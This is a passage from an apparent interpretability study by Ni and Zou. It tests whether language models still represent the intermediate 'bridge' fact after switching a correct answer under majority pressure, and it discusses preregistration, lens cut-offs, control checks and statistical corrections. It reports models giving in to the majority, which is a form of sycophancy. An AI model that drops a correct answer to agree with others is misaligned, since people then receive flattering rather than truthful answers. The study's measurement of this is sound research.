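Another possible explanation is that the model worked back to the bridge from its own correct answer, which was still in the conversation. Ni and Zou repeated the test with that answer hidden, and the bridge remained readable in all four models (last column). Hiding the answer also changed which cases the scores include, since Qwen3.5-4B then switched on 89% of questions instead of 8%.

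The researchers chose the layers and hypotheses on one set of questions, registered them, and then tested them on questions with different bridges. This prevents anyone from searching dozens of layers and reporting only the best. The registrations also record changes of plan. A top-ten cut-off had selected no layers for the first model, so the researchers switched to the top 100 before running any test. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they chose layers where the J-lens had already beaten the logit lens on the first set, so the comparison shows only that the advantage persisted on new questions. They chose Gemma's layers without considering the logit lens, so its result is the fairest comparison.

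Even that comparison depends on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens on Gemma separated the original bridge from the control slightly better than the J-lens did. With a top-ten cut-off, the J-lens score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. Reporting several cut-offs makes it clear that the bridge was detectable but rarely among the highest-ranked words.

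A study also needs a case in which the method should succeed. Ni and Zou had first tried to read multiple-choice letters instead of bridges. To check the method, they instructed the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, then looked for that answer's letter in the readings. The letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed a disagreement known to exist, the low score they had found for models that gave in to the majority was uninformative.

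A similar check on bridges limits what we can conclude from a low score. When the model had to repeat a prescribed answer, the score for its original bridge was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. A model can repeat an answer without working out the bridge, so a score near zero does not show that it changed its answer for good reasons. A high score is more informative, but only the interventions test whether the model uses the bridge.

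Repeated items can make a result look more certain than it is. The 54 cases for Qwen3.5-4B involved only 18 different bridges. When Ni and Zou allowed for this, the 95% interval for the model's score widened from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92. After a further correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 15 registered results remained significant. The sample is also selective. Only 3–9% of the facts in the source dataset passed the test of whether a model knew them, and Ni and Zou kept only categories in which the bridge was readable when the model answered alone.
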